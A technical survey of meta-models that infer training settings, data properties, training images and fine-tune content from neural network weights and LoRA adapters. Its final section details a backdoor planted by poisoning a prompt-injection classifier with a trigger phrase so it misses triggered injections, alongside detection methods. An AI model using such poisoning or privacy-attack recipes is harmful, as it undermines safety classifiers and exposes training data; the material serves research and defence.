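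For the fixed architecture, a deep convolutional network that took all 92,868 weights predicted the dataset, optimizer, activation function, initialization method and use of image augmentation (random changes to the training images) with fairly high accuracy. Batch size, with four options and a chance level of 25%, was the exception. A linear classifier with statistics for each layer was not far behind, and its coefficients show which weights it relied on:

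| Setting | Options | Chance | Most informative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 5 | 20% | first-layer filters, especially the sharpest differences between neighbouring weights |
| Optimizer | 3 | 33% | biases in the convolutional layers |
| Activation function | 4 | 25% | running averages stored by the normalization layers |
| Initialization | 4 | 25% | no single place |

One classifier found the information in these places, but other places may hold it too. In a preliminary test, Eilertsen and colleagues removed the biases and normalization values from the input of deep classifiers that read only fragments of a network, and accuracy hardly changed.

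Each fragment contained 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network. The classifiers had no information about which part of the network a fragment came from, yet they did well compared with classifiers that received all the weights. Initialization was the easiest setting to recognize. The dataset was easier to recognize from the convolutional layers than from the later ones. The filter size of the convolutional layers could be predicted to some extent from the later layers alone, so a choice in one part of a network affects weights elsewhere.

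### Which settings leave a direct trace

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, has the most direct numerical effect. Eilertsen and colleagues did not vary it, but the update rule shows what to expect. With learning rate η, penalty strength λ and error gradient g, a step of plain SGD is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg.

An L2 penalty of strength λ multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate, so after t steps the starting value contributes (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of its original size. With η = 0.01, λ = 0.01 and 50,000 steps, 0.7% of the starting value remains. With λ = 10⁻⁸, the lowest value in the Small CNN Zoo's range, over 99.999% remains, and no meta-model could detect the penalty. The shrinkage depends only on the product of η and λ, so doubling one and halving the other gives the same result. A meta-model can therefore infer from weight norms that the penalty was strong,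 but not what its value was.

Where training hasn't moved the weights far, the size and shape of their distribution still reflect how they were initialized. Some of the initialization methods that Eilertsen and colleagues chose are very easy to distinguish. One sets every weight to 0.1, and another draws weights with a standard deviation of 1, about ten times what the two Glorot methods would give a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs. The Glorot methods differ from each other only in the shape of the distribution, which is uniform in one and normal in the other. During training, the effect of initialization fades fastest in the first and last layers.

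The Adam optimizer adjusts its steps so that parameters with small and large gradients move by similar amounts, while SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Biases are so informative about the optimizer probably because they start at zero, so their final values show exactly how far they moved. The activation function affects the average signal that reaches the next layer, and the normalization layers store this average. Sigmoid outputs, for example, are always positive, while tanh outputs can have either sign.

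Batch size mainly changes how noisy the gradients are and how many steps an epoch takes. Other settings can have similar effects, so batch size is hard to infer from the weights. The number of epochs is also hard to infer, as Schürholt and colleagues found, perhaps because a network changes little late in training.

*Can we infer the presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2023) trains classifiers to detect from weight statistics whether a network was trained with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the updates so that no single training example has much influence. Classifiers using statistics from the last layers transferred best to networks trained on other datasets. Scores were highest when the classifiers also received the recorded hyperparameters, which an auditor of an undocumented model would not have.

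A developer could deliberately hide any of these traces. In a ReLU network, for example, rescaling neurons changes the norms without changing the function, so they could disguise a strong penalty after training.

### Checking a reported score

- Baseline: the score should beat layer statistics with a well-tuned nonlinear predictor, and hyperparameters alone if they are known. If the networks come in families, the average of each family is another useful baseline, as in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* For accuracy, the practical alternative is to run the network. Near 50% accuracy, about a thousand labelled images give a typical error of 1.5 percentage points, the same as the best predictor on the CIFAR-10 networks.
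- Split: networks that share a configuration, a training run or an ancestor should be on the same side.
- Failed runs: the score should hold up after removing networks near chance.
- Overfitting: the collection needs networks with similar training accuracy and clearly different test accuracy. A predictor of generalization should rank these better than training accuracy does.
- Transfer: the test should include networks from another dataset, architecture or training procedure, with both τ and R² reported. For a training setting, it should also include values of the other settings that the meta-model has not seen.

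## Inferring what data a network was trained on

Developers often publish a network without saying what data they trained it on. A meta-model can try to recover this from the weights, but people may want to know several different things about the data:

- Which dataset was it? The meta-model picks a name from a fixed list, as Eilertsen and colleagues' classifiers did with five image datasets.
- Which classes or topics did it contain? The meta-model answers yes or no for each class, so it can describe combinations that were absent from its own training.
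- What was the data like as a whole? An example is whether more than half the people in it were women. The label describes the entire training set, not any one record.
- Which individual examples did it contain? Deciding whether a given record was in the data is called membership inference, and a meta-model for it needs the record as a second input. Reconstruction means producing the record itself.

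Identifying the dataset is probably the easiest of these tasks, because two datasets differ in many ways and any one of those differences may be enough to tell them apart. MNIST and CIFAR-10, for example, differ in contrast and texture as well as in what they depict. Inferring the share of women in a training set, or whether it included a particular record, is probably harder, because the share may be the only difference between two sets and one record is a tiny part of a set.

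### Property inference

Property inference is the task of inferring an aggregate property of the training data. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, set out a procedure that later researchers still follow:

1. Choose a property, such as "more than half the people are women".
2. Assemble many training sets that resemble the target's, half with the property and half without.
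3. Train a model on each one, imitating the target's design and training as closely as possible. These are called shadow models.
4. Train a meta-model to predict the property from the shadow models' parameters.
5. Apply the meta-model to the target.

The shadow models must do reasonably well at their own task, because otherwise training may have changed their parameters too little to leave a pattern (Berthold, 2025). Berthold also extends the method from yes-or-no properties to several ranges of values, to estimate a proportion more precisely.

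Ateniese and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and has full access to the model, which is realistic for software that runs on a customer's machine. They used a decision tree as the meta-model to infer the accent of the speakers in a speech recognizer's training data, and to determine whether an internet traffic classifier's training data had included a certain type of traffic. Accent was not an attribute in the speech data, so the recognizer's parameters reflected it only as a side effect.

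Ateniese and colleagues deliberately used strongly biased training sets, which made their tests fairly easy. A property inference score means little without knowing which alternatives the meta-model had to distinguish. For example, it is much easier to tell whether a network's training data was 50% or 90% women than whether it was 50% or 55%. *On the Risks of Distribution Inference* therefore keeps one ratio at 50% and varies the other, using the share of females in US Census data and in a medical dataset for estimating bone age.

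### Property inference on neural networks

*Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to neural networks, where neuron order becomes a problem. In one case study, the weights of a smile classifier revealed information about how attractive the people in its training photographs were.

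In a master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), Ganju compared three ways to present a network to the meta-model: as a list with the neurons sorted, as a graph, and as a group of sets. Sets worked best in tests on synthetic data, the US Census and MNIST. A set-based encoder applies the same small network to every neuron in a layer and adds up the results, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect the total.

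Sorting the neurons also removes the effect of their original order, but it can be unstable. Suppose the rule sorts neurons by the sum of their weights, and two neurons have sums of 0.50 and 0.51. A tiny change to either can swap them, so two almost identical networks may produce very different lists. Adding up the neurons avoids these jumps.

Weights can reflect properties that the task doesn't require. Princeton CITP's *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?* describes a classifier trained to tell male from female faces. Its lower layers also separated the faces by race, although race was uncorrelated with the task. This shows that the network distinguishes faces by race, but not that its weights reveal the racial make-up of its training set.

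### Larger networks and defences

The set-based encoder became standard. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023) reviews earlier attacks that use the target's weights, and all of them rely on this encoder. Researchers have also extended it to convolutional layers. However, an attacker typically needs hundreds or thousands of shadow models, and few people could afford to train a large model that many times.

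*SNAP*, a method from Northeastern University meant to be more efficient, has the attacker poison part of the target's training data and then query the trained model. This requires access to the data before training, which someone examining a published model doesn't have.

Differential privacy, a standard protection for training data, is a poor defence against property inference. It guarantees that replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. But raising the share of women from 50% to 60% in a dataset of 1,000 people means replacing 100 records, which weakens the guarantee to a factor of e^(100ε). With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one record and 22,000 for a hundred. A bound this loose offers no real protection, though it doesn't prove that the property leaks. Ateniese and colleagues tested their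 attack against a system with differential privacy and found it completely insecure against property inference.

### Why relatives are easier to read

Shadow models take much less compute to train when the target is a fine-tune of a public model, because each needs only a short training run. Models with a common ancestor are also easier for a meta-model to learn from.

In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) used a linear meta-model to predict from an image classifier's weights which classes it had learned. The experiment used 1,000 small classifiers, each trained on 25 classes drawn at random from the same 50 classes of CIFAR-100. Half of the classifiers started from one shared model that had trained for a single epoch on other classes, and the rest started from their own random weights. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the meta-model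 was right 84.4% of the time for classifiers that started from the shared model and 50.2% for the others.

This is probably because classifiers in the same family share a neuron order, so a linear meta-model can assign each weight one fixed coefficient. Adding classifiers from up to three other families to the meta-model's training set lowered its accuracy on the original family to between 68.6% and 75.2%.

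The unrelated networks may still hold traces of their classes despite the 50.2% result, because a linear meta-model can't account for neuron order. Horwitz and colleagues also tried the graph encoder of Kofinas and colleagues on larger classifiers. Even on a single layer, they had to shrink the encoder to fit in a GPU's memory, and the results were close to chance.

### How ProbeX works

A linear meta-model needs a coefficient for every combination of weight and class. For one 768 × 768 matrix from a vision transformer and 100 classes, that makes 59 million. Horwitz and colleagues' method, ProbeX, needs only 2.3 million. It processes a weight matrix X in four steps:

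1. Multiply X by each of 128 learned probe vectors: zₗ = Xuₗ.
2. Shrink each result to 128 numbers with a matrix V that all the probes share, and apply a ReLU.
3. Multiply each result by a small matrix Mₗ that belongs to that probe, and add them up: e = Σₗ Mₗ ReLU(Vᵀzₗ).
4. Multiply e by a final matrix to get one score per class.

Training adjusts the probes and all these matrices together. Without the ReLU, ProbeX would be a linear meta-model whose coefficients must follow a low-rank pattern.

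Horwitz and colleagues train a separate ProbeX on each layer, which takes under ten minutes on a small GPU, and keep the one that does best on validation models. They also train a separate ProbeX for each model family. They assign a new model to the family whose average weights are closest to its own, and this was always correct in their tests.

### How well it recovers classes

For the main test, Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models from each of four ancestors: a ResNet-101 and three vision transformers, two of which (DINO and MAE) had been pretrained without labels. Training settings varied, and each model learned 50 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. The table shows the share of correct yes-or-no answers, where guessing gives 50%.

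| Meta-model | ResNet-101 | DINO | MAE | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 63.1% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 52.2% |
| Linear | 71.3% | 61.4% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| ProbeX | 84.2% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 88.5% |

At 88.5% accuracy, about 12 of the 100 answers for each model are wrong. In a list of 50 predicted classes, roughly 44 would be correct, compared with about 35 for DINO. Layer statistics predict a network's accuracy well but are almost useless for identifying the transformers' training classes, so information about those classes must lie mainly in how the weights are arranged.

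Horwitz and colleagues did not compare ProbeX with running the classifiers on pictures of each class, which anyone with the complete model and suitable pictures could do.

ProbeX was also tested on 10,000 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Each LoRA was trained on 5 to 10 pictures from one ImageNet category. Here ProbeX is trained to output a vector close to the one that CLIP assigns to the category's name. CLIP is a model that represents text and images in a common space. Any category name can therefore be a candidate answer, even one absent from ProbeX's training.

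With 25 LoRAs per category, ProbeX identified the right one of 30 new categories 89.8% of the time. Without the ReLU, this fell to 56.4%. With five LoRAs per category, it identified the right one of 150 new categories 50.5% of the time. It did worse on the categories it had trained on (29.6%), probably because there were 850 to choose from. The linear meta-model did better on those (38.2%).

ProbeX did not have this success with new categories on the image classifiers, where it recognized only classes from its own training. It also fails on new model families, so each family needs its own ProbeX. This may be less restrictive than it sounds, because 20 families accounted for half of the about 250,000 Hugging Face models with a recorded ancestor. Models whose publishers don't name an ancestor could be distributed differently across families.

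### Reconstructing training examples without a meta-model

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered actual training images from a network's weights without learning from any other networks. They relied on a condition that training imposes on the weights. Take a network Φ with weights θ that sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. If training continues long after the network gets every example right, the weights keep growing but their direction settles. Under certain technical assumptions, they then approximately satisfy

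θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label, and ∇Φ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The weights are therefore a sum with one term per training example. For most examples λᵢ can be zero. It is positive only for examples on the margin, where the network's output is closest to the boundary between the classes, so only those can be recovered.

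For a linear classifier, Φ = θ·x and the gradient is the example itself. If the training examples are (2, 1) with label +1 and (0, 1) with label −1, the weights settle in the direction of

0.5·(2, 1) − 1.5·(0, 1) = (1, −1).

Many other pairs of examples would give the same two numbers, so nobody could recover the original pair from them. A larger network provides many more equations, one per parameter. The networks that Haim and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 have about 4.07 million parameters, while 500 training images give about 1.54 million unknowns (3,072 colour values and one λ per image). Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and Haim and colleagues say that it is not entirely clear why their method finds the real images.

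The search starts from random noise, with twice as many candidate images as training images. Gradient descent then adjusts the candidates and their λ values until the sum matches the network's weights. From networks trained on 500 images, this method recovered dozens of training images, which were slightly noisy but recognizable. Model inversion, an older method that looks for inputs that maximize or minimize the network's output, produced only blurry images typical of a class.

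However, Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings and picked the best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker wouldn't have those images, and would need another way to separate good reconstructions from noise.

The conditions were also favourable, because Haim and colleagues used fully connected networks, trained them for a million epochs and started the first layer from very small weights. Reconstruction got worse with larger training sets, more ordinary starting weights or shorter training. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, to networks trained with weight decay instead of small starting weights, and to 5,000 training images. It left convolutional networks to future work.

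### Privacy and auditing

Reconstruction is the clearest threat to individuals because a small classifier can contain recoverable copies of its training data. Haim and colleagues give the example of a medical device whose model was trained on patient records. They don't show that large modern networks leak data in the same way, but their results mean developers can't assume weights are safe to publish just because they look like meaningless numbers.

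Property inference is less of a threat to individuals. Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown* covers a report that describes it as a way to audit whether a developer relied on unrepresentative data. This is mostly right, but aggregate facts can still be sensitive. Ateniese and colleagues were concerned with trade secrets, such as which speakers a company recorded to make its product better than a competitor's. Aggregate facts can also expose individuals. If everyone in a dataset has the same disease, an outsider who learns this and knows that a particular person is in the dataset can infer that person's diagnosis.

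The evidence that meta-models could help audit undisclosed training data is promising, but it comes only from networks that were either small or fine-tuned from the same base model as the meta-model's training examples. An auditor who doesn't know how a developer trained a model can't be sure that the shadow models resemble it. Han and colleagues list scaling to large models as an open question. A developer could also reorder a model's neurons before publishing it, which would probably defeat ProbeX unless the auditor first aligned the model with its ancestor.

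A meta-model's positive results are also less reliable when the class is rare. In Horwitz and colleagues' tests, each class was in the training data of about half the models. Suppose instead that an auditor screens 1,000 models for a class that only 20 of them learned, using a meta-model that is right 88.5% of the time, both for models that learned the class and for models that didn't. It would flag about 18 of the 20, along with about 113 of the other 980, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Screening would still cut the number of models to investigate from 1,000 to about 130.

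## Reading fine-tunes from low-rank updates

LoRA adapters suit meta-models because they are small, contain only what fine-tuning changed and share their base model's neuron order. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) timed several meta-models on adapters sized for the GPT-3 family. Even with adapters for the 175-billion-parameter model, most of the meta-models took no more than a few seconds per adapter.

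### One update, many factorizations

The two factors of a LoRA update, ΔW = BA, are not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA.

At rank 1, G is a single nonzero number. Suppose B is the column (3, 4) and A is the row (−4, 3). Their product has rows (−12, 9) and (−16, 12). Other choices of G change the factors but not the product:

- G = 2 gives B = (6, 8) and A = (−2, 1.5).
- G = −1 gives B = (−3, −4) and A = (4, −3).

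A meta-model that takes the factors as one flat list receives (3, 4, −4, 3) for the original adapter and (−3, −4, 4, −3) for the version with G = −1. These lists are 14.1 apart and point in opposite directions, though the adapters behave identically. Changing the sign of B alone reverses the update, but the resulting list, (−3, −4, −4, 3), is only 10 away from the original.

At higher ranks, G can also mix the columns of B with one another. G has r² entries, so at rank 8 it has 64 degrees of freedom for every adapted matrix. A usually starts from random numbers, so two training runs on the same data can end with quite different factors.

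### Alignment, products and equivariant layers

Putterman and colleagues compared four remedies with an ordinary feed-forward network that takes the flattened factors:

- **Alignment** rotates each adapter's factors to bring them as close as possible to those of a template adapter. A formula gives the best rotation directly. However, a rotation can't undo rescaling, so the version with G = 2 still looks different.
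- **Singular values** of BA are the same for every factorization. They are also the same when B alone changes sign, so they can't distinguish an update from its reverse.
- **Multiplying out** the product BA removes the ambiguity and loses nothing, but it gives up LoRA's small size. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the meta-model's input becomes 256 times larger. This was the only version that ran out of memory in the timing test.
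- **GL-net** uses equivariant layers. Its name comes from GL(r), the group of invertible r × r matrices.

A GL-net layer multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ, and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψ. G acts between the two factors, so it still cancels:

(ΦBG)(G⁻¹AΨ) = ΦBAΨ.

Putterman and colleagues prove that every linear equivariant layer has this form. Applying a ReLU to each entry would break the symmetry, so GL-net scales each whole row of B by a number that depends on the sum of the matching row of BA, and scales the columns of A the same way. Finally, it multiplies the shrunken factors into a matrix of about 32 × 32, which it passes to a feed-forward network.

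GL-net often needed only one linear layer. With one layer, it is a feed-forward network applied to ΦBAΨ, a compressed version of the product BA, much like ProbeX with probes on both sides of the matrix.

The meta-models were tested on three collections of low-rank adapters. The first has 3,900 Stable Diffusion adapters, each trained on 21 photographs of one celebrity. The second has 2,046 adapters, each trained on some subset of the same ten ImageNet classes, with one image per class. The third has 2,000 adapters for Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on science questions from varying sources.

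| Input to the meta-model | Five face attributes | Image classes | Number of images | Question sources | Validation loss (R²) | ARC-C accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened factors | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 51.6% | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Aligned factors | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% | 55.0% | 0.821 | 0.965 |
| Singular values | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 55.1% | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| Product BA | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 62.5% | 0.987 | 0.981 |
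| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 0.998 | 0.987 |

The flattened factors do badly everywhere, so the ambiguity is a serious obstacle in practice. The other rows are more interesting for what they suggest about content (what an adapter learned) and recipe (the settings its maker used).

The face attribute results are good evidence that a meta-model can read the content of a fine-tune from its weights. Putterman and colleagues chose the learning rate, number of steps, batch size and prompt at random for each celebrity, so knowing these settings wouldn't help a meta-model guess whether the person has a beard.

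On the image classes, the singular values may reveal little beyond how many of the ten classes an adapter learned, whereas GL-net seems to identify the classes themselves. The singular values score 65.6%, and someone who knew only the number of classes could score 62.3% by answering "yes" to all ten when it is above five and "no" otherwise. Putterman and colleagues calculated that adding up GL-net's class predictions would give the right total 46.1% of the time, close to the 46.8% it scores when trained to predict the total. GL-net's 90.4% for classes may be slightly too high, because the collection has two adapters for every combination of classes and a random split would often put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

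The same reasoning makes the result on question sources look very weak. Each Qwen2 adapter's training data omitted between 1 and 19 of 19 sources, with every number equally likely. Knowing only how many were missing would be enough to classify sources as present or missing with 75% accuracy. The best meta-model reached 62.5%, so it may not have identified any individual source.

The nearly perfect scores for predicting loss and accuracy probably come from differences in the training recipe. The Qwen2 learning rates range from 0.00001 to 0.001, and the learning rate affects both the size of an update and how well fine-tuning works. Singular values measure that size, and predicting the loss from them alone gives an R² of 0.999. The comparison doesn't include a predictor that receives only the hyperparameters, so it doesn't show how much the weights add.

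### The canonical form in W2T

GL-net deals with the ambiguity inside the meta-model. Han and colleagues' W2T removes it beforehand, by converting every factorization of an update to the same form, which an ordinary transformer can then process. It has four steps:

1. **QR decomposition.** Write B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂. The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, while R₁ and R₂ are small r × r matrices. This gives ΔW = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ.
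2. **Singular value decomposition.** Decompose the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ, then multiply the resulting directions by Q₁ and Q₂. The update becomes a sum of r components, ΔW = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ. Each component responds to one input direction vₖ and writes to one output direction uₖ, with strength σₖ.
3. **Tokens.** Turn each component into one token. Separate learned maps process uₖ and vₖ, another map combines them, and a small network scales and shifts the result according to log(1 + σₖ).
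4. **Transformer.** One transformer processes the tokens of each adapted matrix and averages them, giving stronger components more weight. A second transformer compares the matrices, using labels for their layer and type, and produces one vector for the whole adapter.

In the rank-1 example, B = (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and A = (−4, 3) has length 5 and direction (−0.8, 0.6), so the single component has σ = 5 × 5 = 25. Setting G = 2 changes the lengths to 10 and 2.5 but leaves the directions and σ the same.

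With G = −1, σ is still 25 but both directions change sign. The two signs cancel in the product, so both versions are valid and W2T needs a fixed rule for choosing one. The rule could be to make the largest entry of u in absolute value positive, but this can be unstable. If the two largest entries are nearly equal in size and have opposite signs, a tiny change in the weights can flip the whole token.

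The ambiguity is bigger when two components have the same singular value, because rotating their input and output directions together then leaves the update unchanged. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of components along (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also of components along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Near-ties matter more in practice than exact ties, which are rare in trained adapters. When two singular values are close, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions by a large angle.

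These problems don't seem to have hurt W2T much. When Han and colleagues rewrote adapters with random matrices G, the embeddings barely changed and the predictions stayed consistent. Removing the first two steps made W2T perform about as badly as encoders that take raw factors. Decomposing the small matrix took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for the full product.

### Attributes, accuracy and retrieval

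Han and colleagues trained one adapter for each of 10,177 celebrities, 11,788 bird photographs and 20,000 short texts labelled with emotions. W2T then predicted 40 facial attributes, 312 bird attributes or 28 emotions from each adapter's weights. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a meta-model ranks an adapter with the attribute above one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

| Encoder | Celebrities | Birds | Emotions |
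|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network on raw factors | 51.6% | 47.8% | 49.4% |
| GL-net | 89.5% | 69.8% | 47.8% |
| W2T | 89.6% | 73.7% | 61.3% |

W2T and GL-net are practically tied on celebrities, so removing the ambiguity matters there, but the method for doing so makes little difference. W2T is clearly better on emotions, though its score of 61.3% is still modest.

Han and colleagues also report that W2T predicts some facial attributes more accurately than classifiers that use photographs (96.4% against 89.0% for wearing a necklace). They rightly present this only as context, because W2T's labels record what is true of most of a celebrity's 21 pictures. When few celebrities have an attribute in most of their pictures, always answering "no" is already very accurate.

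The performance-prediction test used 10,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, trained on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions. W2T's accuracy predictions were off by 0.32 percentage points on average, compared with 0.43 for GL-net and 1.29 for the feed-forward network. Every adapter was trained on the same full dataset, so differences in their accuracy can come only from training settings and chance. The result is useful for comparing one's own training runs, but it doesn't show that W2T can distinguish good training data from bad.

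The retrieval test comes closer to measuring content. The encoder gets a query adapter trained on a few examples of a task and has to find adapters for the same task among 1,296 adapters for four tasks. Han and colleagues reused the encoder trained to predict ARC-Easy accuracy, without training it for retrieval. They scored the ten nearest adapters with NDCG@10, which gives more weight to the top positions. A random ordering would score about 25%, because each task accounts for about a quarter of the collection.

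W2T scored 99.1% on harder science questions, 88.0% on programming, 50.8% on yes/no questions and 25.0% on school mathematics. It did best on the task most similar to its training, and its mathematics score was no better than chance. W2T averaged 65.7%, while comparing the raw factors directly averaged 35.7%. W2T's average matches its score for queries trained on 64 examples. It scored 42.8% when queries were trained on one example and 72.0% when they were trained on 256.

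### Counting the training images

The size of an update can also reveal how much data a model was fine-tuned on. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on image sets of different sizes and found that smaller sets produced larger updates. They attribute this to faster overfitting on smaller sets.

Their method, DSiRe, finds the training adapter with the most similar singular values separately for each layer. Each layer votes for the size of that adapter's image set, and the most common answer wins. The predictor learned from 15 groups of images and was tested on 35 others:

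| Possible numbers of images | Correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69.3% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86.1% | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 91.9% | 41.8 images |

DSiRe always picks from a short list, so these scores don't show what it would do with an adapter trained on 25 images. Using only the overall size of each layer's update gave 65.3%, 85.3% and 86.5%, so the full set of singular values adds fairly little in the first two cases. How the layers are combined matters much more. Replacing the layers' separate votes with a single comparison across all layers reduced accuracy in the second case from 86.1% to 48.6%.

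Salama and colleagues suggest that a photo library could use such estimates to bill customers for the images they trained on. An attacker reconstructing training images, as Haim and colleagues did, could also use the estimates to judge when to stop looking for more.

Both uses involve adapters made by other people, so differences in the training recipe are a serious problem. Salama and colleagues kept the other hyperparameters fixed while varying the number of images, and normally used the same random seed for every run. Using a different random seed for each run lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Flipping images horizontally during training, a common way to get more out of a small set, lowered it from 86.1% to 59.7%. A different learning rate would also change the size of the update, so a customer could probably make a small set look like a large one by lowering the learning rate.

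### A space of personalized image models

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, used adapters to change models as well as read them. They trained about 65,000 rank-1 adapters, each teaching Stable Diffusion one person's face from synthetic pictures based on a labelled celebrity photograph. They then flattened each adapter's raw factors into a list of about 100,000 numbers. Flattening is less risky at rank 1, where G can only rescale the factors or flip their signs.

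Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection varies most, then reduced each list to 1,000 coordinates. In this smaller space, a linear classifier for an attribute such as "has a beard" gives a direction n. Adding a multiple of it to an adapter's weights,

θ_new = θ + αn,

produces a new model that draws the same person with a beard, in any setting. Drawing the 1,000 coordinates at random gives a model of a person who wasn't in the collection.

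These edits are stronger evidence of what the weights encode than a classifier's score, because changing the weights along a direction changes the pictures in the expected way. The edits also preserved identity fairly well. Measured with a face recognition network, the similarity between the old and new faces was 0.72 after an edit to narrow the eyes, compared with 0.52 after asking for narrow eyes in the prompt.

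The space can also help learn a new face from a single photograph. Ordinary LoRA training on one picture overfits, and the faces it produced scored 0.43 in similarity to the person. Adjusting only the 1,000 coordinates raised this to 0.64, close to the 0.69 that ordinary training reached with several pictures. Smaller collections of fine-tunes, covering 120 dog breeds and 197 car types, also gave usable directions.

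The directions reflect correlations in the data. If most bearded people in the collection are men, the direction for beards will also make a face more masculine. Dravid and colleagues found that directions for such pairs of attributes overlapped less as they added models. The space also represents people with rare features poorly.

### Other ranks, learning rates and base models

A change of rank is the easiest of these to handle, because the product BA has the same shape at every rank. Putterman and colleagues trained meta-models on rank-4 adapters for celebrities and tested them on adapters of ranks 1 to 32. GL-net and the version that multiplies out BA worked well except at rank 1, unlike the version that uses singular values. W2T could accept a different number of tokens, but all of Han and colleagues' collections use rank 8. Salama and colleagues trained a new predictor for each rank.

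LoRA also multiplies BA by a constant, which people often change together with the rank. Two adapters with the same B and A but different constants behave differently, so a meta-model for public adapters should account for the constant.

The evidence has a bigger gap on learning rates. Han and colleagues trained their celebrity adapters with four learning rates and split them at random, so W2T's training set includes examples of all four. Training on three and testing on the fourth would better test whether W2T recognizes faces regardless of how the adapter was trained.

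To see whether W2T works on a new base model, Han and colleagues trained it on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on adapters for version 1.5. Its AUROC was 89.2%, compared with 89.3% for a W2T trained on version 1.5. This is encouraging, but the two versions are closely related. The canonical form removes only the ambiguity between B and A, so the directions u and v still refer to the base model's own neurons. In an unrelated base model, the same entry of u would refer to a different neuron, and W2T would probably fail for the same reason that ProbeX fails on new model families.

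### Full fine-tunes

Full fine-tuning changes the weights directly, so ΔW has no factorization ambiguity. But a 4,096 × 4,096 difference can have 4,096 components instead of 8, and keeping only the strongest few may discard a weak but important change. GL-net's compression is easier to adapt because ΦΔWΨ doesn't require factors, though it has to process the whole matrix. Full fine-tuning can also alter biases and other parameters that LoRA usually leaves alone.

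Computing ΔW requires the exact base model. If an analyst subtracts the wrong version, ΔW also includes the weight changes from whatever training separates the two versions. With the right version, subtraction can recover an adapter that was merged into the base model, apart from rounding errors. A singular value decomposition then gives the adapter's canonical form. Han and colleagues didn't test merged adapters.

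In *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues extended DSiRe beyond LoRA with a collection of over 3,600 models and reported that it works across several kinds of fine-tuning. Their headline error of 0.36 images is the same as the earlier LoRA result, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works on full fine-tunes. The training recipe could matter even more for full fine-tunes. The choice of optimizer alone greatly affected how far the weights moved in Falk and colleagues' vision transformers, and it could easily hide the effect of the number of training images.

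## Detecting backdoors from weights alone

A backdoor detector has to decide whether a network has a hidden response to some trigger, without knowing the trigger or the response.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding a few poisoned examples to the training data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) did this to a LoRA adapter that makes a small language model classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are inputs containing instructions meant to hijack a language model. Lelle copied some injections from the training set, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each, labelled them harmless and added them to the 546 original examples.

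| Poisoned examples added | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Injections missed when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 100% |

The adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples is exactly as accurate on ordinary prompts as the clean one, but it misses every injection that contains the trigger. Testing likely phrases reveals the backdoor only if one of them is close to the trigger. At full strength, the backdoor activated on 96% of prompts with other RFC numbers, but on only 17% of those citing other standards with the same structure.

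### Classifying the answers to learned queries

Early meta-models for this task were probing encoders, which run the suspect network on learned queries and classify its outputs. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), Xu, Wang and colleagues trained one on many clean and backdoored networks built for the same task as the suspect network. A review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), gives an example with 2,048 networks of each kind and ten queries.

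Xu and colleagues varied the triggers and the attackers' goals across the backdoored networks, because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues used less varied triggers in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019). *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes these triggers as fixed square patterns.
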